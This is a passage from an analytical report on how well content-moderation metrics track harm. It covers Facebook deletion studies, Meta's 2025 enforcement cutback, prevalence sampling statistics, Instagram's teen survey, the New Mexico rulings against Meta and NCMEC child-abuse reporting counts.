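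The method also tends to miss the most effective removals. If a post went up after one check and Facebook deleted it before the next, it might not appear in the data. Automated filters often remove posts within seconds, before almost anyone sees them. The 24–30% figure is better read as an estimate for posts that stayed up long enough for an outsider to notice them.

### What happens after a deletion

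Prevented dissemination counts only the audience of the removed post, but a deletion might also change what people write next. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) found that it did. Cheng worked at Meta, which gave the team access to data that outsiders don't have. They used 412 million public comments that adult US users wrote in English between June and August 2022.

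Facebook's software scored each comment from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, so people saw it only if they changed their settings to show all comments. Above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. Comments just above a threshold are much like those just below it, but Facebook treated them differently, so comparing them is a bit like an experiment in which chance decides which comments to delete.

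The comparison needs one correction. Facebook sometimes deleted comments below the threshold, for example because a user had reported them, and sometimes spared comments above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, which divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion:

effect of deletion = jump in later rule-breaking / jump in probability of deletion

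If comments just above the line were 40 percentage points more likely to be deleted, and their authors later committed 0.05 fewer violations on average, a deletion would prevent an estimated 0.05 / 0.4, or 0.125, violations.

| Who or what Facebook acted on | Later comments hidden or deleted, just below the threshold | Estimated change due to deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | 1.5 | −0.95 |
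| Threads with more than 20 earlier comments | – | No significant effect |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| First-time offenders, next 28 days | – | −0.19 |
| Repeat offenders, next 28 days | – | −0.28 |

One deletion roughly halved a first-time offender's violations over the following week. In short threads, rule-breaking fell even when the researchers left out the original author, so the deletion seems to have stopped the conversation from getting worse. First-time offenders also posted 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, but the researchers could no longer detect that effect after three weeks. The drop in rule-breaking lasted all four weeks.

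In short threads, violations fell partly because people commented less. Threads just below the deletion threshold received about 28 further comments, and deletion reduced that by 13. By a rough calculation, violations per 100 comments fell from about 5.4 to 3.8, a smaller proportional drop than in total violations.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on later behaviour, but it may still protect people by reducing how many see the comment, which the study did not measure. The estimates for deletion may be too low, because comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden already. They also apply only to borderline comments near that threshold, so deleting an unmistakable death threat could have a stronger or weaker effect.

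Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured rule-breaking by the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, which is itself an enforcement count. Here a lower count is the good result, although companies usually present a higher one as good. That reading is fair because the same software judged both groups, so it should have caught about the same share of rule-breaking comments in each. But if people whose comments Facebook had deleted learned to disguise their threats, the count would fall without any change in how they treated others.

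Removals can reduce harm, but how much depends on the circumstances. Deleting a comment at once and warning its author seems to work well in a short thread, but taking down a news page's spam after a day accomplishes much less.

### Meta's rule change of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta deliberately began to remove less content. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would "catch less bad stuff" but would also take down fewer innocent people's posts, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*. Because Meta made the change suddenly and for its own reasons, it is something like a natural experiment, and researchers can compare what happened before and after.

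Meta changed several things at once, which complicates the comparison. It limited proactive enforcement mainly to illegal and high-severity content and relied more on user reports for the rest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it also required more confidence before removing a post and switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. In the removals formula, the enforcement changes lower recall and should raise precision, while the new hate speech rules lower the share of posts that count as violating.

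| Quarter | Hate items acted on, Facebook | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 5.8 million | 10–20% of removals in December, excluding large spam attacks | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | 3.4 million | US mistakes cut by about half | About 0.09% |
| Q2 2025 | – | US mistakes cut by more than 75% | Higher than in Q1 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.2 million | Under 10% of removals worldwide | 0.19–0.20% |
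| Q4 2025 | – | Similar, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | – | About 9% of removals worldwide | 0.20–0.21% |

Action against hate on Facebook dropped by 79% in three quarters, and on Instagram it dropped by 73%, from 7.4 million items to 2 million. Spam removals on Facebook fell by half in the first quarter alone, from 730 million to 366 million. When an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, for a plausible explanation of the 79% drop, he answered, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

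#### Fewer mistakes

Meta presented the change as a success because mistakes fell. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction in the US of more than 75% on a weekly basis. But the number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong, so it falls with removals even if that share stays the same. A company that removed 79% fewer posts with no improvement in precision would make 79% fewer mistakes. Social Media Today made the same objection at the time.

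Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is the fairer test, and by that measure the gain looks modest. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80–90%. It reported more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, and about 91% and 92% respectively by mid-2026. Even this comparison is loose, because the first estimate leaves out large spam attacks and the later ones may not. Facebook still made more than 36.5 million mistaken removals in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

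This episode comes closer to a Goodhart effect than the proactive rate does. In January 2025 Meta adopted fewer mistakes as a goal, and the easiest way to make fewer mistakes is to remove less. Meta later attributed the second-quarter rise in violent and graphic content to changes it had made to reduce mistakes. But the mistake count still measured mistakes, and people whose harmless posts stayed up benefited. The episode looks more like the case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's moderator, who does more of the work that the employer rewards and less of the rest.

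#### Prevalence barely moved, with exceptions

Prevalence didn't jump in most categories when Meta cut removals, though it should have if removals had been holding back a large amount of harmful content. Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged in each of its reports through mid-2026, apart from a few problem areas it listed. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

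One explanation is that the removals had never made much difference to what people saw. If, in line with the leaked 2021 estimate, Facebook's removals eliminated only 5% of the views that hate speech would otherwise receive, ending all of them would increase those views by about 5%. Prevalence would rise from, for example, 0.020% to 0.021%, and a figure rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent would not change. Facebook's detection had probably improved by 2024, so the true effect could have been larger, but rounding could still have concealed it. In July 2026 Good put hateful conduct at roughly 0.02% of content, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*. Anything from 0.015% to 0.025% rounds to 0.02%, so prevalence could rise by as much as two-thirds without changing the rounded figure.

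Violent and graphic content is the main exception. Its prevalence on Facebook roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta first attributed the rise to more sharing and fewer mistaken removals, then mainly to better training for the reviewers who label the samples, and in 2026 to "real world events". Better training had already raised the measured figure in 2024, before the rule change, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). So part of the tripling reflects stricter labelling, and the rule change probably explains only some of the rest.

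Some falls in prevalence suggest that enforcement does affect exposure. Meta credited adjustments to its detection technology for a fall in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook in late 2025, from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to close gaps in its enforcement against nudity, and the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Both the figures and the explanations come from Meta. The company also began using AI tools to measure prevalence around the same time, which makes figures from before and after harder to compare.

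#### When the rule itself gets narrower

Flat prevalence has another possible explanation, at least for hate speech. Removals and prevalence both count violations of the rules in force at the time. If a company permits something it used to forbid, those posts stay up but no longer count as violations.

Suppose a sample of one million views includes 300 views of posts that count as hateful under a company's rules, a prevalence of 0.03%. The company then changes the rules to allow posts that account for 100 of those views. Prevalence falls to 0.02%, although every user sees the same feed as before. If people respond by posting more of the newly permitted content, and views of it double to 200, a sample of the same size would contain 400 views of hateful posts by the old standard, but the published figure would still be 0.02%.

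The removal count falls too, because the company no longer has reason to remove posts it now permits. A reader could see fewer removals and lower prevalence and conclude that hate speech had declined, when by the old definition it had risen by a third. To find out which happened, reviewers would have to label the same samples under both sets of rules. The rule changes concerned hate speech, so they probably affect the figures for violent and graphic content much less.

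#### A forecast and a count from outside

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, expected much worse results than Meta's figures show. In *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), it warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. It also estimated that 277 million more harmful posts a year could appear on Facebook and Instagram, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*.

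The forecast was right that enforcement would fall. By the third quarter of 2025, Meta was acting on about 10 million fewer hate items per quarter across the two platforms than at the end of 2024, or about 40 million fewer a year. Enforcement against hate had fallen by about three-quarters but had not stopped. Hate is only one of the categories in the forecast, so this drop can't confirm or refute the total. Some of the removals that no longer happened would have been mistakes, and some would have involved posts that the new rules allow.

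In June 2026, CCDH published a direct test using nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, 50 from each party, in the six months before and after Meta eased its moderation rules. Abusive comments rose from roughly 24,000 to 78,000, according to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, both slightly more than fourfold (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

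This count has an important advantage over Meta's, because CCDH did not have to follow Meta's changing rules. But CCDH used two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to classify the comments. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that manual checks found the results about 79% accurate. Could the errors account for the increase?

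Labelling errors probably don't explain the rise in abusive comments. The 79% probably means that human checkers agreed with about four in five of the abusive labels, because an error rate of 21% across all eight million comments would mean nearly 1.7 million errors, over sixteen times the number of comments that the models labelled abusive. If so, about 21,000 of the 102,000 abusive labels were wrong. Even if all those errors fell in the second period, abusive comments would have risen from 24,000 to about 57,000. On the same assumptions, violent threats would have risen more than threefold, from 1,800 to about 5,600. This check doesn't cover abuse that the models missed, which could have been more common in one period than the other.

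People may also have written more comments. But for the *rate* of abuse to have stayed the same, about 1.9 million of the eight million comments would have to come from before the change and 6.1 million from after it. Comments on the same politicians could possibly triple in a heated year, but that would be a large increase.

The cause of the increase is harder to establish than the increase itself. Meta changed its rules in the same month that a new president took office, and the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman was killed in the year that followed. Anger at politicians might have grown even if Meta had kept its rules. Comparing these results with comments on the same politicians' accounts on a platform that did not change its rules would help separate the two explanations. The increase may also be exaggerated, because researchers see only the comments that are still up when they collect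 them. If CCDH collected comments from both periods at the same time, moderators and users had more time to delete the older ones.

A separate count by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, also found an increase. Antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress rose nearly fivefold, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). But the ADL's data run from January 1 to April 7, 2025, so the baseline before Meta's announcement is less than a week long, and the data have the same problem of political timing. The ADL later reported that Instagram failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content that its researchers flagged. If that is typical, it is a serious weakness in a system that now depends more on user reports, though the ADL may define hateful content more broadly than Meta's current rules do.

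Meta's flat prevalence and CCDH's fourfold increase can both be accurate. Prevalence is an average over everything people view on Facebook, where users publish billions of posts a day. A few tens of thousands of abusive comments over six months would not move that average, however frightening they were for the 100 people who received them. Figures for particular targeted groups could show such a change, but Meta does not track hateful conduct by targeted group. None of the major platforms could tell the Australian commission from their own data whether antisemitism on their services was rising or falling, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can’t measure antisemitism*.

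## Do prevalence estimates and user surveys measure harm better?

Prevalence avoids the main weakness of removal counts because it covers the posts that nobody removed. To estimate it, a platform takes a random sample of content views, asks reviewers to label each one against the written rules, and divides the number of violating views by the sample size.

Facebook lists four reasons why people see violating content. The platform may detect a post only after people have seen it, take time to review it, or review it and wrongly leave it up. It is also possible that nobody detects or reports the post. A removal count misses the last two groups, but a sample of views includes all four. The sample also weights each post by how often people saw it, since a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be included than a post with one.

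### How precise is the estimate?

Suppose reviewers label n views and find that a share p of them are violating. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value for about 95 in 100 such samples, is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Facebook put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05% of views in 2021. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 views would contain about 50 violating ones, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.036% to 0.064%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many views.

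A sample of 100,000 views is large enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.05% from 0.5%, but not to follow small changes. If prevalence fell by a fifth, from 0.05% to 0.04%, the number of violating views in the sample would drop from about 50 to about 40, which could easily happen by chance. Even with 350,000 views in each sample, a standard significance test would detect the fall only about half the time. Rarer violations are even harder to measure. If one view in 100,000 is violating, more than a third of 100,000-view samples will contain none.

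A larger sample does nothing to correct labelling mistakes. Let s be the share of violating views that reviewers recognize, and f the share of harmless views that they wrongly label as violating. The measured prevalence is

m = p·s + (1 − p)·f

where p is now the true prevalence. When p is 0.05%, there are about 2,000 harmless views for every violating one, so even a tiny f matters. If reviewers recognize every violation but also mislabel 0.05% of harmless views, m is 0.10%, twice the true value. If better training then cuts f to 0.02%, the published figure falls to 0.07%, although users see exactly what they saw before.

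A platform that knows s and f can correct for them by calculating the true prevalence as p = (m − f) / (s − f). But it has to know f very precisely. If m is 0.10%, s is 100%, and f is known only to be between 0.03% and 0.07%, the true prevalence could also be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.07%.

Asking a second reviewer to confirm each violation would reduce false positives. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would mislabel the same harmless view only once in four million. But confirmation would also miss more real violations. If each reviewer recognizes 80% of them, both would recognize only 64% under the same assumption. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an ambiguous joke may well mislead both people.

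### What an average over views leaves out

Within a policy area, a mild insult and a vicious one count equally toward prevalence. Prevalence is also a share of views, so it can fall because people see more of everything else. If someone sees 2,000 posts a week and one of them is violating, prevalence is 0.05%. If the app then switches to shorter videos and the same hours produce 4,000 views, prevalence drops to 0.025%, but the person still sees one violating post a week.

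Material that the rules permit does not count, however upsetting it is. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee what he learned while leading Facebook's user-protection engineering from 2009 to 2015: well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break company policy, and in half of the experiences teenagers flagged as the most intense, the content looked harmless to outside observers. A comment about a girl's shoes may be part of a bullying campaign that only her classmates would recognize, and a reviewer who sees it alone will label it harmless.

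Estimates based on what people see in their feeds also miss harm in private messages. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a March 2025 deposition that users sent most sexually explicit images in private messages, and that Meta had to consider privacy when reviewing them, according to Rozen (2026). Such estimates also miss harmful contact that may involve no violating content, such as a stranger asking a 13-year-old where she lives.

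### What Instagram asked its users

In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed users about what had happened to them. Bejar was by then a consultant to its well-being team, and The Record reports that his team created the questionnaire. The survey, called BEEF (short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework), reached almost 240,000 users, according to CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*.

Instagram (2024), an internal presentation that became a court exhibit, explains the survey's method. The survey ran from June 27 to July 8, 2021, on a random sample of users. It covered 22 issues, and the software picked five at random for each person. A typical question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or not at all. Anyone who reported a recent issue then answered questions about one such experience,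 including where on Instagram it took place, how often it happened and what they did about it.

| Experience in the previous seven days | All ages | Ages 13–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw false or misleading content | 30.3% | – |
| Witnessed hate | 25.3% | – |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 19.2% | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys |
| Saw unwanted nudity or sexual images | – | Nearly 20% |
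| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% | 13% |
| Was a target of bullying | – | 8.6% of girls, 14.4% of boys |
| Saw someone self-harm or threaten to | 6.7% | 8.4% |

The rates for all ages come from CCDH's summary. The figure for self-harm among 13- to 15-year-olds comes from Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026), which draws on Mosseri's deposition.

Higher figures also circulate. In October 2021 Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in a week, 21.8% had been bullied and 39.4% had compared themselves negatively with others. The research team later revised the first figure to 13%. The other two seem to have shrunk by about the same proportion, since both are far above the court exhibit's rates for boys and girls.

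In the survey's broadest figure, 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds reported at least one of the five issues they were asked about. CCDH describes all 22 issues on the list as harms, but they include seeing too many ads, having trouble posting a picture and the app crashing, so the figure is easy to misread.

The specific rates are more informative, and they cover the contact that prevalence estimates miss. Among users who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages, and 93.8% did not know the other person.

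We can't work out from a weekly rate how many teenagers are affected over a longer period. If the same 13% received unwanted advances every week, the monthly rate would also be 13%. If a random 13% received them each week, about 43% would receive at least one over four weeks. Bejar said that the monthly rate was obviously higher than the weekly one, and it almost certainly is, but we can't tell from these answers how much higher.

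#### Very few bad experiences become reports

In the same email, Bejar wrote that 51% of users had a negative experience each week, that 1% of those users reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it and about one would get the content removed. The 51% is probably the figure that includes ads and crashes. If so, this calculation exaggerates the gap between harm and removals, because users with those problems had no post to report. The reporting and removal rates are still very low. The small number of user reports also helps explain the high proactive rates that platforms publish.

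The number of people who report harm depends heavily on the reporting form. At Facebook before 2015, Bejar's group built a tool that asked teenagers what was happening and how they felt, and tested the wording with them. When the work began, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who started the questions finished them. By the end, 82% did, even though the new version had more steps. A better form could increase a platform's count of user reports several times over even if the amount of bullying stayed the same.

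### How both figures can be true

CCDH contrasts the survey with Facebook's 0.05% prevalence figure for hate speech and argues that a huge denominator can hide high rates of harm. The different denominators do explain much of the gap, because prevalence is a share of views, the survey result is a share of people, and each person accounts for many views.

If someone has n independent views in a week, the chance of at least one violating view is

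1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05% and n = 2,000, the chance of seeing hate speech at least once is 63%. For a heavy user with 10,000 views, it is more than 99%. So a platform can truthfully report that 99.95% of views are free of hate speech while most of its users see some in a given week.

Views are not really independent, because a recommendation algorithm shows people more of what they have already watched. In every row of this table, 1,000 hypothetical users have 2,000 views each, and 1,000 of the two million total views are violating, so prevalence is 0.05%.

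| How the violating views are spread | Users who see at least one | Average number each of them sees |
|---|---|---|
| One per user | 1,000 | 1 |
| At random | About 632 | 1.6 |
| All among 50 users | 50 | 20 |

The last row may be the most worrying, since 20 posts about self-harm in a week could do far more damage to one vulnerable teenager than one post each could do to 20 others. Lubin (2026), in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, argues that severe harm is highly concentrated in this way. He cites data showing that the most active 1% of New Mexico teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram between 2020 and 2024. People who spend that long on the apps have many more chances to come across something harmful, although time spent is not the same as harm.

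The survey also allows a rough check on prevalence. About 25.3% of users had witnessed hate in the previous week, and those who had saw it three or four times on average. That is 0.76 to 1.01 encounters per user, averaged over all users. If users have 2,000 views a week each, prevalence is about 0.04–0.05%, almost the same as Facebook's published figure.

The match is partly luck. The 2,000 views are an assumption, the survey covered Instagram rather than Facebook, and users may call something hateful that Meta's rules allow. But the match shows that "one user in four" and "one view in 2,000" can both be true of much the same situation, so the survey's high rates don't prove that the prevalence figure was false. The figures for unwanted sexual advances can't be reconciled this way, because most advances happen in messages.

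### Meta's objections

Mosseri said in his deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that Meta does not generally share their results. According to Rozen, Meta spokesman Andy Stone added that the figure on nudity came from a survey of users' experiences, not a review of posts.

Stone is right that the survey cannot show what share of posts broke Meta's rules. But a review of posts cannot show what share of teenagers saw nudity they did not want to see. The better measure depends on what the reader wants to know, and a parent probably cares more about what teenagers saw.

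Mosseri's objection also has some merit. People may remember something from two weeks ago as having happened this week, which would make the weekly rates too high. The questionnaire doesn't define an unwanted sexual advance, and its question on bullying includes being insulted or left out, so some people who said yes had milder experiences than the label suggests. People who agree to take a survey about bad experiences may also have had more of them than other users.

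Other errors probably make the rates too low. The survey missed people who had left Instagram because of harassment. People who reported an issue also had to answer a series of further questions before giving their age, while people with no issue went straight to the age question, so those with bad experiences had more opportunities to give up. Instagram has ages for only 67.5% of respondents. If 200 of 1,000 teenagers had a bad experience, and 60% of them reached the age question compared with 80% of the rest, the results for teenagers would show 120 affected out of 760, or 16% instead of 20%.

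Most of these errors matter less when the survey compares two groups who answer the same questions. Instagram surveyed users who had received the first half-year's changes and a holdout group from which it had withheld them. This comparison gave the company information that it could not have got from removal counts. Users with the changes were less likely to report seeing disturbing violence or having trouble posting, but more likely to have concerns about data privacy. The other issues showed no significant difference. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, so any effect on those issues was probably small.

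### A partial proxy from the start

Prevalence estimates were always a partial proxy for harm, because they never covered private contact or upsetting content that the rules permit. The gap between these estimates and teenagers' experiences is therefore not evidence of a Goodhart effect.

There does seem to be pressure to improve the figure, though. Bejar testified that once Meta adopts a metric, it gives employees concrete incentives to move it. He wants regulators to make companies report each quarter the percentage of teenagers who experienced unwanted sexual advances. That would direct attention to something closer to the harm, but it would also put companies under pressure to lower the survey result. A company that writes the questions and decides whom to ask could reduce the reported rate without making anyone safer. For example, it could place the question after a long series of others,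 so that more of the affected teenagers drop out before reaching it.

### The New Mexico case

In 2026 a court considered whether Meta's published figures gave the public enough information. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company in 2023. At the first of two trials, his lawyers argued that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were for children. Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff replied that the company had repeatedly warned people that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he told the jury (Poritz, 2026, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*).

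The jury rejected that defence in March and found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. Jurors worked through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including the prevalence of content about teen suicide, according to LAist's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*. They found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

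The 75,000 is an estimate of people, not posts. The judge had told jurors to count the under-18s in New Mexico who used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used it if informed. One juror, Linda Payton, said the jury compromised on the number of teenagers, so the figure does not measure how many were harmed.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part of the case without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reported. Findings 62 to 64 in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) deal with Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which contain its prevalence estimates.

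Finding 62 is that these reports do not adequately disclose the risks to young users or correct Meta's misrepresentations about its platforms. Finding 63 is that the reports are hard to reach. Demonstrations in court showed that Meta's home page does not link directly to the section of the site that contains them. In the app, users have to open a menu, choose "help" and then find the community guidelines. Nothing directs people to the reports when they sign up.

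Finding 64 relies on testimony from Lubin, an expert witness for the state. He said the reports were "assessing Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems" and did not show the real prevalence of those problems. He concluded that the reports did not give teenagers enough information to know how often users encounter suicide content, eating disorders and sexual exploitation.

Lubin's criticism is accurate for removal counts and proactive rates. It is less fair to prevalence, because a random sample of views includes posts that Meta's systems never detected. The stronger objection to prevalence is that Meta decides what counts as a violation.

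Huff's defence also has a weakness. A warning that some harmful content gets through would be true whether it reached one teenager in 10,000 or one in five, so it gives parents no idea of the scale. Meta's own estimate was that nearly one in five 13- to 15-year-olds had seen unwanted nudity. Still, the jury considered many statements by Meta and its executives, so its verdict was not specifically about the prevalence figures.

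Meta said after both the verdict and the August ruling that it would appeal. If the ruling stands, Meta will have to provide a clearly visible way to report unwanted sexual advances throughout its platforms in New Mexico, with human review within 48 hours. Reports would probably rise even if the advances became less common, which would make enforcement counts harder to interpret.

In August, Meta also agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A separate New Mexico jury, in a case mainly about privacy, found that Meta had told 26 wilful lies on subjects that included hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The penalty was $25 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay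 New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

### Estimates that do not depend on the platform

To estimate prevalence in Meta's sense, outsiders would need a random sample of what people see, and the platform holds those records. Lubin notes that independent researchers have lacked access to internal data, which makes their findings easier for companies to dispute. The alternatives are to pose as users or to ask people directly.

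New Mexico's investigators created accounts for fictional children aged 14 and younger. The state's lawsuit alleged that these accounts received sexually explicit images and posts even though the fictional children had shown no interest in them. A test like this can establish that such material reaches children's accounts and how the company responds, but not how often real children receive it, because the investigators decided how many accounts to create and how the fictional children behaved.

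Surveys can provide a rate. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, has studied young people's experiences online since 2019, and its annual survey covers sexual solicitation by other users (*Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025*, 2026). Like Instagram's survey, it has the weaknesses of self-report, but the platforms do not control the questions or decide whether to publish the answers.

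In an estimate presented at the New Mexico trial, Jennifer O'Brien, an expert on child sexual abuse, found that 70,784 children in the state experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023. Her estimate counts children instead of views and is not limited to what one company's rules forbid. But it covers a whole year and abuse through any technology, so it can't be compared directly with Instagram's weekly 13% or used to work out how much of the abuse took place on Meta's platforms. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court noted that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion, in which they threaten to release sexual images of a victim.

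All of these figures measure exposure or abuse, and estimating the resulting injury takes another step. Zachary Ward, another of the state's experts, tried to do this using the medical literature and a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media.

Meta's experts disputed Ward's analysis and testified that research does not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. The judge found Ward's conclusions reasonable and consistent with the other evidence. Ward adjusted for other influences that the student survey recorded, but a survey from a single year can't easily show whether social media use or unhappiness came first, and unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more. His estimate also covers social media as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the harm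 Meta's platforms caused.

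## Do reports of child sexual abuse material track abuse?

A report of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) does little for a child until somebody outside the company acts on it, whereas removing a post can protect people by itself. The report's value therefore depends on what the company puts in it and whether the police can use it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has collected such reports through its CyberTipline since 1998. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for the year, about 170,000 from the public and the rest from companies.

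### From a company to the police

Many reports start with software. NCMEC's analysts check an abuse image at least three times and then add its hash, a short code that identifies the file, to a list. Companies can choose to compare files on their systems with this list, and 78 had access to it at the end of 2025. Matching hashes finds only files that somebody has already identified. To find new material, companies rely on machine-learning classifiers and complaints from users.

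The company sends a report to NCMEC, which tries to work out where the offence took place and which police force should receive the report. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough for the police to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it contains too little, or if the image is viral and companies have already reported it many times. About 77% of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States. Within the country, NCMEC passes reports to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which are specialist police units, and to other agencies.

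The police may then need a warrant to look at the file. Under a 2016 federal appeals court ruling, officers in New Mexico must get one if nobody at the company opened the file first.

The number of reports also differs greatly from the number of abused children. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Each new copy can hurt the person in it, but it doesn't mean someone has abused another child.

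### Why companies over-report

US companies must report CSAM once they become aware of it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Grassley (2026), a letter to NCMEC from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes the requirement to report "as soon as reasonably possible" and NCMEC's complaint that the law doesn't specify what a report must contain.

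A company that knowingly fails to report risks a fine, but it faces no comparable penalty for a mistaken or nearly empty report. It saves the cost of checking and leaves that work to NCMEC and the police. Takáts's "crying wolf" model of banks has the same imbalance in penalties.

High counts are also good publicity for companies. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Meta finds and reports more child sexual abuse material than anyone else in the industry. NCMEC later complained that many companies "regularly tout" their totals without disclosing that millions of reports lack basic information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

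The REPORT Act allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Between 2024 and 2025, enticement reports rose by 158% to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the Act, and thinks the trafficking figures now give a more realistic picture of a crime that companies previously had no duty to report. That is plausible, but NCMEC also found "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, many of which police could not pursue. This fits the crying-wolf model, but NCMEC's totals don't show whether successful investigations stayed flat or fell, as the model also predicts.

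### Amazon's million reports

In 2024 Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon uses to report material from its AI work, filed 30,759 reports, or about 84 a day. In the first half of 2025 Amazon filed about 380,000 reports, more than 2,000 a day, and ticked the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form.

The public learned of this in July 2025, when The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The Times wrote in its headline that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase" a couple of months later, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

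The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* why the number did not support that reading. She and a colleague had interviewed companies and NCMEC staff and found that people tick the box for several reasons. The report might concern an AI-generated image, a written request for one, or an old abuse image that was either uploaded to a chatbot by a user or found in training data. Unless the company adds an explanation, these reports all look the same.

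On January 29, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered to train AI models (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data*, 2026). Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. So at least 78% of the reports behind the "flood" did not involve AI-generated images. Grassley's letter of March 2 cites the Bloomberg investigation but still presents the total of 440,419 AI-related reports for the same six months as a sign of growing danger.

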